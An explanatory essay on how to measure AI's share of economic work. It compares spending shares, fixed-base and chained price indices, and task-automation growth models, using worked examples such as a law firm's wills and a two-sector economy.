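# Measuring AI's share of economic output when automation makes the automated work cheap

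## What a share of the economy's work can mean

AI's share of economic output is the fraction of an economy's valuable work that artificial intelligence systems perform instead of people. Economists use such shares to track automation and forecast growth, and some definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, set a threshold for such a share. To compute the share, an analyst first divides work into tasks, which are units of work that a person or a machine can perform, such as drafting a will or mending a roof. Because different tasks have no common unit, the analyst then weights each one by its monetary value.

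Most of the difficulty is in deciding how to weight tasks. When AI takes over a task, the task usually gets cheaper, so AI can do more of the work while accounting for less of the spending. A statement such as "AI does 30 percent of valuable work" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies which prices it uses and from which year.

### The farming puzzle

American farming shows the same problem over two centuries. Weiss (1992) estimated in *U. S. Labor Force Estimates and Economic Growth, 1800-1860* that 71.4 percent of the country's workers, including enslaved people, farmed in 1820. An older series by the economic historian Stanley Lebergott put the share at 78.8 percent. Producing an acre of wheat, or about twenty bushels, took fifty to sixty hours of work with a walking plough, a sickle and a flail, according to Historical Statistics of the United States (2006).

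Machines then took over one step after another. Olmstead and Rhode, in *Farms and Farm Structure*, date the arrival of the mechanical reaper and the thresher to the 1830s. The combine, which merges the two, harvested about half of American wheat acreage by the late 1930s and almost 95 percent by 1950. Dimitri, Effland and Conklin (2005), in *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy*, count 21.6 million work animals on farms in 1900 and find that tractors had essentially replaced them by 1970. Over the century, agriculture's share of the workforce fell from 41 percent to 1.9 percent. Yet farm output nearly tripled between 1948 and 2017, while hours of farm labour fell by more than 80 percent, according to government estimates in Western Livestock Journal's *US labor productivity per hours worked has grown* (2022).

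Head counts give a rough idea of how much of the old work machines now do. Weiss puts the farm workforce of 1820 at 2.25 million people, in a country of 9.6 million. The American Farm Bureau Federation, a trade body, puts direct farm employment today at about 2.5 million jobs, in a population some 35 times as large. At the 1820 ratio of farm workers to inhabitants, the United States would now need about 80 million of them. So machines, with help from fertiliser and better seed, now do about 97 percent of the farm labour that the old methods would require. The estimate is crude because diets and exports have changed, but no plausible correction would bring it near half. Since farming occupied seven workers in ten in 1820, machines now do more than two-thirds of what Americans then did for a living, even without counting spinning or hauling.

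Yet nobody concludes from this that machines do two-thirds of the valuable work in today's economy. American farms contributed $222.3 billion in 2023, about 0.8 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Ag and Food Sectors and the Economy*, and even that sum pays for land and farmers as well as machinery. Food has become cheap. Olmstead and Rhode note that when the reaper was new, many people still spent as much as half of their income on basic foodstuffs; in 2024 the average American household spent 12.9 percent of its budget on food of every kind. The rest went to other things, including many kinds of work whose productivity grows slowly and whose relative price therefore rises. Economists call this the Baumol effect.

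The 97 percent and the 0.8 percent are consistent because the first compares hours of labour under old and new methods, while the second compares sums of money at today's prices. The choice of measure matters even within a single year. In 1930, farming employed 21.5 percent of American workers and produced 7.7 percent of GDP, according to Dimitri and colleagues.

### How national accounts turn work into money

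Suppose a law firm charges $1,000 for a will, of which $800 is for drafting it and $200 is for an hour of meeting the client and checking the text. The next year, the firm uses an AI system for the drafting and pays an AI company $5 per will. Competition between law firms lowers the price of a will to $250.

Spending is price times quantity. If the firm sold ten wills at $1,000 each in the first year and twenty at $250 each in the second, its sales fell from $10,000 to $5,000. These figures are nominal output, meaning output valued at the prices of the year of sale. Nominal output halved, although the firm sold twice as many wills.

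Real output is output with price changes removed, leaving only changes in quantity and quality. Statisticians calculate it by dividing nominal output by a deflator, a price index set to 1 in a reference year. Here the price has fallen to a quarter, so the second year's deflator is 0.25, and $5,000 divided by 0.25 is $20,000. Real output has doubled, as has the number of wills. The calculation assumes that an AI-drafted will is as good as the old kind. *Fundamental Concepts* (2019), a handbook chapter from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US accounts, treats changes in quality as changes in quantity. If the new wills failed in court more often, the deflator should fall by less than three-quarters, and real output would less than double.

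Deflating the output of a single product only requires dividing its value by a price index. But an economy has many products, such as haircuts and steel, whose prices change by different amounts, so a deflator for the whole economy has to give each one a weight. According to the handbook, the total change in quantity has to be calculated, and the method depends on what the analyst needs it for. The choice of method matters little when all prices move roughly together, but it can determine the result when one kind of work becomes a hundred times cheaper than another.

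A separate issue in measuring GDP is double counting. The law firm's $250 already includes the $5 it paid for drafting, and the AI company's $5 includes, say, $1 for electricity. Adding up everyone's sales would give $256 for a will that cost the client $250. Statisticians therefore add up value added, which is a producer's sales minus the inputs it bought from others (its intermediate inputs). The law firm's value added is $245, the AI company's is $4, and the power company's is $1 if one ignores its fuel. The sum is $250, which is what the client paid. The Bureau of Economic Analysis explains this with the example of a car and its tyres, and its 2007 figures give an idea of how much is double counted. American producers' gross output, which counts the tyres twice, was $26.2 trillion, and GDP was $14.5 trillion.

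An AI company that sells to other businesses is like a tyre maker that sells to carmakers. The value of what its customers sell already includes its revenue, so adding that revenue separately would count it twice.

### Three amounts that people call the value of AI's work

Someone could value AI's work on the will at $5, because the AI company received that much. They could also value it at $250, the price of the finished will, or at $800, what the drafting cost when a lawyer did it. Each figure has an equivalent for the whole economy, and people who quote one often sound as if they mean another.

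The income of AI firms is the easiest of these to define, though still hard to observe. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, had limited information about companies' margins, so they worked up from data centres. They converted electricity use into hours of chip time, priced the hours at rental rates, assumed that half of the computing served customers and half went into developing models, and added a 50 percent markup to the customers' half. This gives $164 billion of American AI services revenue in 2025. They then add $110 billion of computing for training, which they treat as investment, and subtract about $23 billion for electricity and labour from outside the AI sector. The result, which they call nominal AI GDP, is about $250 billion, or roughly the revenue of the US scheduled passenger airlines. This is a reasonable, if approximate, measure of the sector's income,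 but it has an obvious defect as a measure of work done, because it changes with the price of the work. If a rival offers the same drafting for $1 tomorrow, the AI income on each will falls by four-fifths, even though the work is unchanged.

Counting AI-made output at its sale price avoids that defect but credits AI with other people's work. The $250 also pays for the lawyer's hour, the office and the firm's liability if the will turns out to be invalid. Crediting farms with everything spent on food would be the same mistake. The USDA Economic Research Service attributes 5.5 percent of GDP to agriculture, food and related industries together, nearly seven times what farms alone contribute, and Olmstead and Rhode report that the farmer's share of the consumer's food dollar fell from about 50 percent in 1913 to about 20 percent. If every input were credited with the full sale price, electricity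 would account for nearly all of GDP, because it goes into nearly everything that anyone sells, and the shares of AI, electricity and lawyers would add up to far more than 100 percent. "Output that AI helped to make" is a valid category, but subtracting it from GDP does not give everyone else's contribution.

Researchers who test AI systems on professional tasks tend to value the work by what it would cost to have a person do it. *AlphaEval* (2026) multiplies an hourly wage by the hours a qualified person would need and, for American workers, by 1.3 to cover benefits such as health insurance and paid leave. A language model first estimates the hours, and experts in the field adjust the estimate. Five hours of a lawyer's time at $100 an hour would come to $650. The firm might bill the client $800 for the same work, because the bill also covers overheads and profit, so the value of the work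 depends on whether it is measured by labor cost or by price. AlphaEval uses both American and Beijing wages, so the same five hours would also have a different value in each place.

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) applies the idea to 220 tasks from 44 occupations. It assigns a dollar value to an AI system's output if the output beats or ties with a human expert's, and it records the cost of running the AI separately. Its main comparison is with experts who worked without AI, because the deliverables and dollar values of AI-assisted experts would depend on which model they used. For the will, the value would be $800 and the cost $5. Keeping the two separate is sensible because their average would be meaningless.

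The human price also has problems. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems built for professional tasks, warns against equating human pay or working hours with actual economic return, partly because people still have to check and correct what the AI produces. Demand can also change when prices fall. The law firm now sells twenty wills a year, up from ten, and the ten additional clients may well have been unwilling to pay $1,000. Valuing the drafting of their wills at $800 each therefore uses a price they may never have accepted. Finally, once AI drafting is available for $5, no lawyer can charge $800 for the same text, so the human price has to be what people charged before AI arrived, and it becomes more out of date the longer AI does the task.

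### An economy with two kinds of work

The methods for combining prices and quantities are easier to compare when they are all applied to one small economy with the same numbers. This economy has two kinds of work. Desk work is anything a person can do at a computer, including drafting wills. Hands-on work is work such as nursing, roofing and cutting hair. One unit of either is the amount that one unit of money bought at the start, so both prices begin at 1. People begin by doing 50 units of each.

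AI then takes over all the desk work. The price of desk work falls to 0.01, so buyers increase their purchases from 50 units to 500. Hands-on work does not change.

| | Quantity before AI | Price before AI | Quantity after AI | Price after AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk work | 50 | 1 | 500 | 0.01 |
| Hands-on work | 50 | 1 | 50 | 1 |

Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the price of AI output of a given quality has been falling by about 94 percent a year. At that pace, a hundredfold fall in price would take less than two years. Their estimate compares AI with earlier AI, while the table compares AI with people, so it shows only that price falls of this size happen.

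The table makes one large simplification by assuming that displaced desk workers add nothing to hands-on output, which stays at 50 units. In reality, many of them would look for hands-on jobs, which would raise the output of hands-on work or lower its price. Dimitri and colleagues describe a similar shift in American farming, crediting its rising productivity with freeing much of the population for the nonfarm occupations that supported later growth. Leaving this shift out makes the example a poor forecast, but it keeps the hands-on row constant, so any disagreement between two methods comes from how they treat desk work.

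Two smaller assumptions keep the arithmetic short. The first is that a unit of desk work has the same quality whether a person or an AI system produces it. The second is that all work is sold directly to final buyers and uses no intermediate inputs. Sales therefore equal value added, and AI firms' income per unit equals the sale price of 0.01. The human price is 1 per unit, the price before AI.

Defensible estimates of AI's share of this economy's work range from 9 percent to 100 percent, even though they all use the same numbers from the table. The estimate depends on whether a unit of desk work counts at 0.01 or at 1, how to treat the 450 units that nobody bought until they were nearly free, and whether the question concerns the level of output or its growth.

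## Why automated tasks shrink as a share of spending

The lowest of those estimates, 9 percent, is AI's share of current spending. Buyers spend 5 on desk work (500 units at 0.01 each) and 50 on hands-on work, so desk work makes up 9 percent of the total. Before AI, it accounted for half of all spending. In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol explained why rapid progress in one kind of work tends to shift spending to other kinds.

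### Baumol's two sectors

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, described an economy with two sectors that use only labour. Output per hour grows year after year in one sector as methods improve, but stays the same in the other, often because customers are paying for the worker's time itself. For example, a half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labour to perform, and playing it faster would not make the players more productive.

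Both sectors hire from the same pool of workers, which ties their wages together. Suppose a factory worker makes ten shirts a day and a barber gives ten haircuts, so a haircut costs as much as a shirt. Output per factory worker then doubles, and factory wages double with it, so the labour cost of a shirt stays the same. Barbers could now earn twice as much in the factory, so they will only keep cutting hair for twice the pay. A haircut now costs as much as two shirts, even though barbers are no more or less productive than before. If the factory keeps improving, the relative price of a haircut rises without limit.

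Whether barbers also receive a larger share of spending depends on what their customers choose to buy. If people always buy one haircut per shirt, a growing share of the workforce has to cut hair, and the economy's growth rate falls towards zero because almost everyone works in a job where productivity doesn't grow. If people keep spending half their budget on each, the workforce stays evenly divided and haircuts become rare relative to shirts. Baumol considered both cases, and his argument about costs holds in either, but the conclusion about spending depends on which one describes demand.

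### How far the share falls

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how strongly buyers shift towards a good when its relative price falls. If σ is 0.5, a 1 percent fall in the relative price of desk work raises its quantity relative to hands-on work by about 0.5 percent. The simplest assumption is that σ is the same at every price, which economists call constant elasticity of substitution (CES).

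Let p be the price of desk work relative to hands-on work. In the two-work economy p starts at 1 and the quantities start out equal, so under CES the quantity of desk work per unit of hands-on work is p^(−σ). Multiplying by the price gives spending on desk work per unit of money spent on hands-on work, which is p^(1−σ). The share of desk work in all spending is therefore

p^(1−σ) / (p^(1−σ) + 1).

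With p = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, p^(1−σ) is the square root of 0.01, or 0.1, so the share is 0.1 divided by 1.1, or 9 percent. The example already used this elasticity, since purchases rose tenfold when the price fell to a hundredth of its original level. The law firm's clients showed the same elasticity when they bought twice as many wills after the price fell to a quarter.

| σ | Desk work bought at p = 0.01 (units) | Desk work's share of spending |
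|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 199 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 500 | 9% |
| 1 | 5,000 | 50% |
| 2 | 500,000 | 99% |

AI has the same abilities and the same costs in every row. When σ is 1, buyers purchase enough extra desk work to offset its lower price, so its share of spending stays the same. When σ is below 1, the share falls as desk work gets cheaper, and when σ is above 1, it rises. A spending share of 9 percent therefore depends as much on what buyers want as on what AI can do, and nobody could infer either from the share without knowing the other.

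### Evidence on how buyers respond

Nordhaus (2008), in *Baumol's Diseases*, tested Baumol's predictions on American industries from 1948 to 2001. Much as Baumol expected, when an industry's productivity grew one percentage point a year more slowly than the rest, its prices rose about one point a year faster, so the gains from productivity went mostly to buyers. The real output of the stagnant industries fell relative to the others, which rules out buyers consuming in fixed proportions, such as one haircut per shirt. But it did not fall enough to offset the rise in relative prices, so the stagnant industries' share of the economy grew, and this shift lowered overall productivity growth.

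An elasticity between zero and one would produce this pattern, though other causes could contribute. Incomes rose over the same half-century, and richer people may want more medicine and schooling regardless of price. Statisticians also find it hard to measure what service workers produce, a problem that *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* discusses, so productivity may have stagnated less than the figures suggest.

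Computers are a closer analogue to AI. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) plots the share of American private business income that goes to the owners of computers and other information technology. That share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. A chip now holds some 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, and computers have spread into nearly every line of work, but the fall in price has outweighed this growth.

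*Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2018) compares a model of demand with two centuries of data on American textiles, steel and motor vehicles. Over the nineteenth century, machines took over about 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cotton cloth, yet the number of textile workers grew. Cloth had been so expensive that most people owned few clothes, and they bought much more as prices fell. By the middle of the twentieth century, people had plenty of clothes, so further price cuts sold little extra cloth and employment in the mills collapsed. Steel and cars later followed a similar pattern.

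In Bessen's model, people have many uses for a good and value some more than others. When the price is high, a price cut makes many more uses worthwhile, but once the price is low, few uses are left to add. Demand therefore goes from elastic to inelastic as the price falls. As long as labour makes up most of the cost of cloth, the number of weavers the industry can pay is roughly spending on cloth divided by the wage. So if a rapidly mechanising trade employs more and more workers, buyers are spending more on its product.

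Desk work could follow the same path, so σ may not be constant. AI's share of spending might rise for years while cheap legal advice or software attracts new customers, and fall only once demand is satisfied (unless new goods keep demand growing). *AI and Scale* (2026), which models the automation of computer-vision tasks, finds a related pattern within firms. The elasticity of substitution between labour and AI falls from above one to below one as adoption spreads, and labour's share of income first drops and then recovers. This elasticity describes how firms produce rather than what customers buy, but its decline is another reason to doubt that a single elasticity holds at every stage of automation.

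### A ceiling on output

The elasticity also limits how much richer cheap desk work can make the economy. When σ is 0.5, the CES formula for total output takes a simple form. Let D be the quantity of desk work and H the quantity of hands-on work, each as a multiple of its starting level, and let Y be total output on the same scale. Then

1/Y = 0.5/D + 0.5/H.

In the example, D is 10 and H is 1, which makes Y about 1.82, a gain of 82 percent. If desk work became free and D grew without limit, the first term would approach zero and Y would approach 2. Output can at most double because people want legal advice and software together with nursing and roofs, and the quantity of nursing and roofs has not changed.

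Jones and Tonetti derive the general ceiling. If a group of tasks with share s of spending becomes infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output grows by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)),

provided that σ is below 1. With σ at 1 or above there is no ceiling. Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP, so with σ = 0.5 an unlimited supply of it would raise GDP by about 2 percent. They also consider all the cognitive work that people do, which they take to be half of labour's two-thirds of GDP. With σ = 0.3, performing that work with infinite productivity would raise GDP by less than a fifth.

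The result is very sensitive to σ. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a calculation by Charles Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, taken to be 50 percent of inputs, and GDP rises by 19 percent. The ceiling formula gives the same figure for s = 0.5 and σ = 0.2. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2026) uses 0.66 as the central value of σ in a similar model, which would let output nearly quadruple under the same formula.

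"Nothing else changes" is also a strong condition, because it means the displaced desk workers never produce anything again, as in the two-work economy. If they all took up hands-on work and did it as well as the people already there, H would double and the ceiling would rise from 2 to 4. The calculation for cognitive work leaves out the same adjustment. Its ceiling would still be finite with the adjustment included, but without it the result is better read as the effect of the cheap work alone than as a forecast of GDP.

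### Why small gains are a poor guide to large ones

A simpler rule, which needs no elasticity, applies to small improvements. Charles Hulten proved in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs* (1978) that, in an efficient competitive economy, a small productivity gain in one industry raises total output by the gain times the ratio of the industry's sales to GDP. In the two-work economy, where nobody buys intermediate inputs, that ratio is the spending share, so at the start 1 percent more desk work adds 0.5 percent to output. In a real economy, firms also sell to each other, so the ratios add up to more than one. The 2007 figures for gross output and GDP give a total of about 1.8.

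Hulten's theorem relies on competitive prices, which measure the value to buyers of a small increase in each good but not of a large one. Applying the initial 50 percent share to the whole tenfold increase in desk work implies that output rises by the square root of ten, to about 3.2 times its starting level. Using the final share of 9 percent gives about 1.2 times. The CES formula gives 1.82 times, which lies between the two because the share falls continuously as desk work becomes plentiful. The theorem is correct at every point along the way if the analyst keeps updating the share.

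*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi, 2019) extends the theorem to larger changes. It adds a term for how an industry's share changes with its productivity, which depends on elasticities of substitution, the links between industries and how easily workers and capital can move. When goods complement each other, large productivity gains raise output less than the theorem suggests, and large losses reduce it more. In the two-work economy, doubling desk work raises output by 33 percent, compared with 41 percent if shares stayed constant. Halving it lowers output by 33 percent, compared with 29 percent under constant shares. The standard example of such a loss is oil in the 1970s, which was a small part of spending until it became scarce.

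Hulten's theorem is suited to forecasting modest cost savings from AI over a few years, which is how Daron Acemoglu used it in 2024, but not to forecasting the effect of a hundredfold fall in the price of half the economy's work.

### The race between cheaper tasks and more tasks

The example so far assumes that AI does a fixed set of tasks. If σ is below one, the share of spending on those tasks can only fall as they get cheaper. But AI keeps taking over new tasks, and the spending on them is added to AI's share. Suppose that, after the changes in the table of the two-work economy, AI learns to do a fifth of the hands-on work at just under the human price. Total spending hardly changes at first, but 10 of the 50 units of money that went to people now go to AI, so AI's share rises from 9 to 27 percent. If the price of that work then also falls to 0.01, spending on it drops from 10 to 1, and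 AI's share falls back to 13 percent, even though AI now does work that originally accounted for 60 percent of spending.

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, build a growth model around this race. Machines perform a fraction β of all tasks and people perform the rest, with K units of capital and L units of labour spread evenly over their respective tasks. If σ is 0.5, spending on automated tasks divided by spending on the others equals

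(β/(1−β))² / (K/L).

Automating more tasks raises the numerator, while accumulating more machines per worker makes automated output plentiful and cheap, which raises the denominator. If β rises from one-half to two-thirds, the numerator quadruples, so capital per worker would also have to quadruple to keep the share constant.

In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks is automated every year. The automated fraction of tasks climbs towards 100 percent, but automated goods' share of GDP rises only to around one-third and stays there. People still earn about two-thirds of all income while doing a shrinking part of the work. The automated share holds steady only because newly automated tasks keep adding to it, while the share of spending on tasks automated earlier keeps falling. Aghion and colleagues do not present one-third as a prediction.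 The result depends on the pace of automation relative to investment, and if automation is fast enough, the automated share of GDP approaches 100 percent. They say economists don't know enough to determine which force will be stronger.

In the two-work economy, with σ = 0.5 and every automated task at a hundredth of the human price, AI would need to take over tasks that originally made up 91 percent of spending before it accounted for half of current spending.

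### Measuring the race since 1950

Jones and Tonetti estimate how the race has gone so far. Their model again assumes that machines or people can do each task, that firms choose whichever is cheaper, and that tasks complement each other, with σ = 0.3. They base this value on estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour, which must exceed σ in their model. One literature survey reports a mean of 0.3, and two recent papers find values between 0.4 and 0.7. The March 2026 version of their paper covers the American private business sector from 1950 to 2023, agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and computers, motor vehicles, retail and software from 1987 to 2017. Official accounts provide the data on output, on labour and capital, and on the income each of these two inputs earns.

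No official series records which tasks machines perform. Jones and Tonetti had OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool, list tasks that each sector has needed throughout the period and that people could in principle do, then estimate, for ten-year intervals, how much of each task had been automated. The average of these estimates across tasks is the automated fraction. They use capital's share of income as the spending share of automated tasks, because in their model machines do those tasks without human help.

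| Private business sector | 1950 | 1975 | 2000 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of tasks automated | 33% | 55% | 72% | 81% |
| Capital's share of income | 35% | 33% | 33% | 42% |

The automated fraction of tasks more than doubled, but machines' share of income barely changed for fifty years and then rose by nine percentage points. A measure based only on income shares would have missed nearly all of the automation that happened before 2000.

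The growth accounting measures how much this automation contributed to growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth left after subtracting the contributions of additional capital and labour. Replacing a person with a machine adds nothing to TFP at the moment of the switch, because a firm switches when the two cost the same. TFP rises afterwards because machines improve faster than people. TFP growth therefore equals a baseline, made up of human improvement and other sources, plus capital's share of income times the difference between the machine and human rates of improvement.

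To separate these terms, Jones and Tonetti assume that the next tasks to be automated use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines. TFP in the private business sector grew by 1.2 percent a year. Under their assumption, the baseline is at most −0.1 percent, and machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

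They then calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no more tasks after 1950, so that only the price effect operated. The automated tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen from 35 percent to almost zero by 2023, and further improvements would have added next to nothing to output. At least 87 percent of the sector's TFP growth would have disappeared. In agriculture, the loss would have been 28 percent. For the other industries, with automation frozen in 1987, it would have been 20 percent in computers, 57 percent in motor vehicles, and 50 percent in both retail and software.

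With the same model and data, automation accounts for none of the growth if the analyst counts only the switch to the machine, and for 87 percent of it if the analyst also counts the machine's later improvement.

The 87 percent estimate is very uncertain. It falls to 57 percent with σ = 0.1 and rises to 134 percent with σ = 0.5, meaning that productivity would have shrunk. If automation proceeded at half the estimated pace, the minimum advantage of machines over people drops from 3.6 points to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti report no figure for lost growth in that case. The result depends heavily on an AI system's judgement of how automated a task was in, say, 1957, and on how finely it divided the work into tasks. In the January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti called this the weak link in their results. That version put the machines' advantage at 5 points or more and attributed essentially all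 TFP growth since 1950 to automation, so the revision lowered the estimates but didn't change the direction of the finding.

### From the past to the future

The second half of the paper extends the model to research. New ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks, which produces more ideas. Jones and Tonetti simulate this at two speeds. If machines keep improving as they have in private business, growth rises only to 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above what steady growth would have produced. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones's slides for a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), show slightly higher figures for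 the slow case and 13 percent growth by 2040 for the fast one.

At each speed, the simulations have three possible endings. If machines eventually do every task, capital's share of income rises to 100 percent and growth explodes, a limit that Pascual Restrepo has also studied. If people always keep 3 percent of tasks, capital's share falls to zero, because all spending ends up going to the work people still do, which remains scarce. If the fraction of tasks people do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, capital's share settles at a little over a third. In the slow case, income per person follows almost the same path for 75 years in all three endings. A capital share of around 40 percent in 2050 would therefore be weak evidence of how close the economy was to full automation.

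Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that even the fast case is too slow and expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. The post accepts the model's structure but disputes how long people will remain the bottleneck. It also says that a later version of the model uses σ = 0.2. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work likely to stay human for decades include calming a patient with dementia through the night and rewiring a renovated building. Bayesian Investor expects AI to exceed human productivity at any such task that growth requires by about 2030, with general-purpose robots doing the physical work. The forecast for robots may prove wrong, but a low elasticity does hold back growth only while some essential input improves slowly, and historical rates of automation are weak evidence about machines that can learn most tasks.

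Even if AI did all of the work, some things would remain scarce. Conversable Economist mentions land and natural resources, which AI cannot create, and Bayesian Investor expects energy to be a limit after 2030. If people want these things along with everything that machines make, money will go to whoever owns them, and AI could account for only a small share of spending.

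## Valuing AI's work at the prices of a fixed year

An automated task shrinks as a share of spending because each year's spending uses that year's prices. A fixed-base index removes this effect by valuing every year's quantities at the prices of one chosen year, called the base year. The best-known version, named after the nineteenth-century economist Étienne Laspeyres, takes its prices from the start of the period. It measures the change in real output as

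Σ p₀q₁ / Σ p₀q₀,

where p₀ and q₀ are the price and quantity of each kind of work in the base year, q₁ is its quantity in the later year, and Σ means adding up over all kinds of work.

In the two-work economy, both base-year prices are 1, so output before AI was worth 100. After AI, the economy produces 500 units of desk work and 50 units of hands-on work, worth 550 at base-year prices, so real output is 5.5 times its old level. AI does all the desk work, so its share of output at base-year prices is 500/550, or 91 percent, although its share of spending is 9 percent. Desk work also accounts for the entire increase of 450, so its contribution to growth is 100 percent.

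### How much of the old work AI can do

Base-year coverage also uses old prices, but it gives a different result because it uses old quantities too. It is the fraction of a past year's spending (or wages) that went to tasks AI can now do. Before AI, buyers spent half their money on desk work, and AI can now do all of it, so coverage is 50 percent regardless of the 450 additional units.

Suppose the price of desk work falls by another factor of ten, to 0.001. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, buyers increase their purchases to about 1,580 units, and AI's share at base-year prices rises to 97 percent. Coverage stays at 50 percent because AI can't do any new tasks. If a law banned AI from desk work, coverage would still be 50 percent, since AI could do the work, but AI's share at base-year prices would drop to zero.

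Coverage of 50% means that someone who wanted to reproduce the base year's output could hand half of it, by value, to AI. The estimate that machines now do more than two-thirds of what Americans did for a living in 1820 is also a coverage figure, weighted by jobs instead of value. Some definitions of advanced AI, including ones by Holden Karnofsky and Tom Davidson, set a threshold for this kind of coverage.

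### What fixed prices make easy

Steindel's *Chain-weighting*, a 1995 briefing from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, credits fixed prices with simplicity and with totals that equal the sum of their parts. At fixed prices, real GDP equals real consumption plus real investment, government spending and net exports. In the two-work economy, the shares of 91 and 9 percent add up to 100, and if desk work were split into wills, software and bookkeeping, their shares would still add up to 91. Chained components don't generally add up to the total, so AI's share of real output has no exact value under chained indices.

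Fixed prices also prevent a task's weight from falling when AI takes it over and its price drops. If drafting a will cost $800 in the base year, it counts as $800 of work whether a lawyer does it or an AI company charges $5 or $1 for it. AI's share at base-year prices can fall only if people's output grows faster than AI's. This is an advantage over spending shares when tracking automation over decades, because spending shares barely moved in the second half of the twentieth century even as machines took over many tasks.

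### The choice of year

The base year does not have to be the first one. The two-work economy looks very different at the prices that prevail after AI.

| Prices used | Output before AI | Output after AI | Growth | Desk work's share after AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI (1 and 1) | 100 | 550 | 450% | 91% |
| After AI (0.01 and 1) | 50.5 | 55 | 9% | 9% |

Both rows use fixed prices and the same quantities. They differ because buyers usually increase their purchases most where prices have fallen most, so old prices give heavy weight to whatever grew fastest. Moving the base year forward therefore tends to lower measured growth.

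Steindel illustrates this with an imaginary economy that makes potato chips and computers. Every five years from 1977 to 1992, the number of computers doubles and their price halves, from one machine at $10,000 to eight at $1,250 each. Potato chip production rises from 10,000 bags to 13,000, and the price per bag rises from $2.00 to $3.50. The growth figures below are Steindel's, and the computer shares follow from the same prices and quantities.

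| Base year | Growth in output, 1977–92 | Computers' share of 1992 output |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 253% | 75% |
| 1982 | 142% | 55% |
| 1987 | 82% | 34% |
| 1992 | 53% | 18% |

Buyers in this example spend $10,000 on computers every year, so even a good with constant spending can account for anywhere between a fifth and three-quarters of output. At 1977 prices, total growth also seems to speed up, from 40 percent in the first five years to 66 percent in the last five, even though computer production doubles in each period and chip production always rises by 1,000 bags. This happens only because computers, valued at their old price, make up a growing share of the total. Valuing AI's work at human prices should produce a similar acceleration, even if AI's output and everything else each grow at a constant rate.

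Steindel also describes a factory that can make either widgets or computers from the same materials and labour. The two sell for the same price in 1995, but computers cost more than widgets in 1987. If the owner switches from widgets to computers in 1995, real output at 1987 prices rises, although the factory's output is worth no more at current prices. AI companies could do this on a large scale. Suppose one charges $5 for drafting a will, which used to cost $800, and $5 for a product description, which used to cost $50. If it moves its chips from descriptions to wills and sells as many wills as it sold descriptions, its output at human prices rises sixteenfold while its customers pay the same.

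### Work that nobody would have bought at the old price

At pre-AI prices, the desk work in the two-work economy is worth 500, although total spending before AI was only 100. Buyers bought 450 of the 500 units only because the price had fallen.

The demand curve gives an idea of what those units are worth to buyers. With σ at 0.5 and hands-on output fixed at 50, buyers take D units of desk work when the price is (50/D)². They would pay about 0.96 for the 51st unit, 0.25 for the 100th and 0.01 for the 500th. These prices add up to about 45 over all 450 extra units, which is ten times what buyers paid for them and a tenth of their value at the old price. The CES formula gave a gain of 82 percent in total output, while the fixed-base index gives 450 percent.

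Cheap work is also more likely to be wasted. If an AI system can draft a will for $5, a lawyer might have it write twenty versions and throw away nineteen. At the old price of $800 each, those drafts would count as $16,000 of work for one client. Counting only the version the client receives would fix this case, but old prices would still overstate the value of anything clients would never have ordered from a person.

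Some of AI's work has no base-year price. A company might have an AI system analyze every customer call it has recorded and report the complaints by the next morning. No human team sold that service in the base year. Leaving it out of the measure values it at zero. Pricing it by the hours people would have needed could value it at more than the company's revenue, even though the company would have gone without the report rather than pay that much.

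### Why the United States dropped fixed prices in 1996

Computers exposed these faults in the American accounts, which had used fixed prices since about the Second World War. According to Steindel, the price index for office and computing equipment fell an average of 11 percent a year between 1985 and 1995, while business spending on it, measured at 1987 prices, grew 20.9 percent a year. At that rate, a product's contribution to real GDP doubles in less than four years.

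The Bureau of Economic Analysis dealt with this by periodically moving the base year forward, from 1972 to 1982 and then to 1987. Each move cut the weight of computers and revised past growth rates. The move to 1987 prices alone lowered annual growth for 1982 to 1988 by an average of 0.3 percentage points. For comparison, Steindel cites estimates that the decline in American saving, a major economic worry of the 1980s, reduced growth by 0.5 points. Freezing the base year would have ended the revisions, but the prices would have become more outdated every year.

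In 1996 the bureau switched to a chained index, which measures growth between neighbouring years using the prices of both. Some critics complained that the change would hide a technology boom. They also suspected that the official figures already understated growth in individual industries by overstating inflation, and they saw no reason to lower the figure for total growth before fixing that. Steindel answered that there was little evidence of a boom in the economy as a whole, and that a routine move to 1992 prices would have lowered recent growth figures anyway. Productivity growth picked up in the later 1990s, which weakened the first answer, but the second was still correct.

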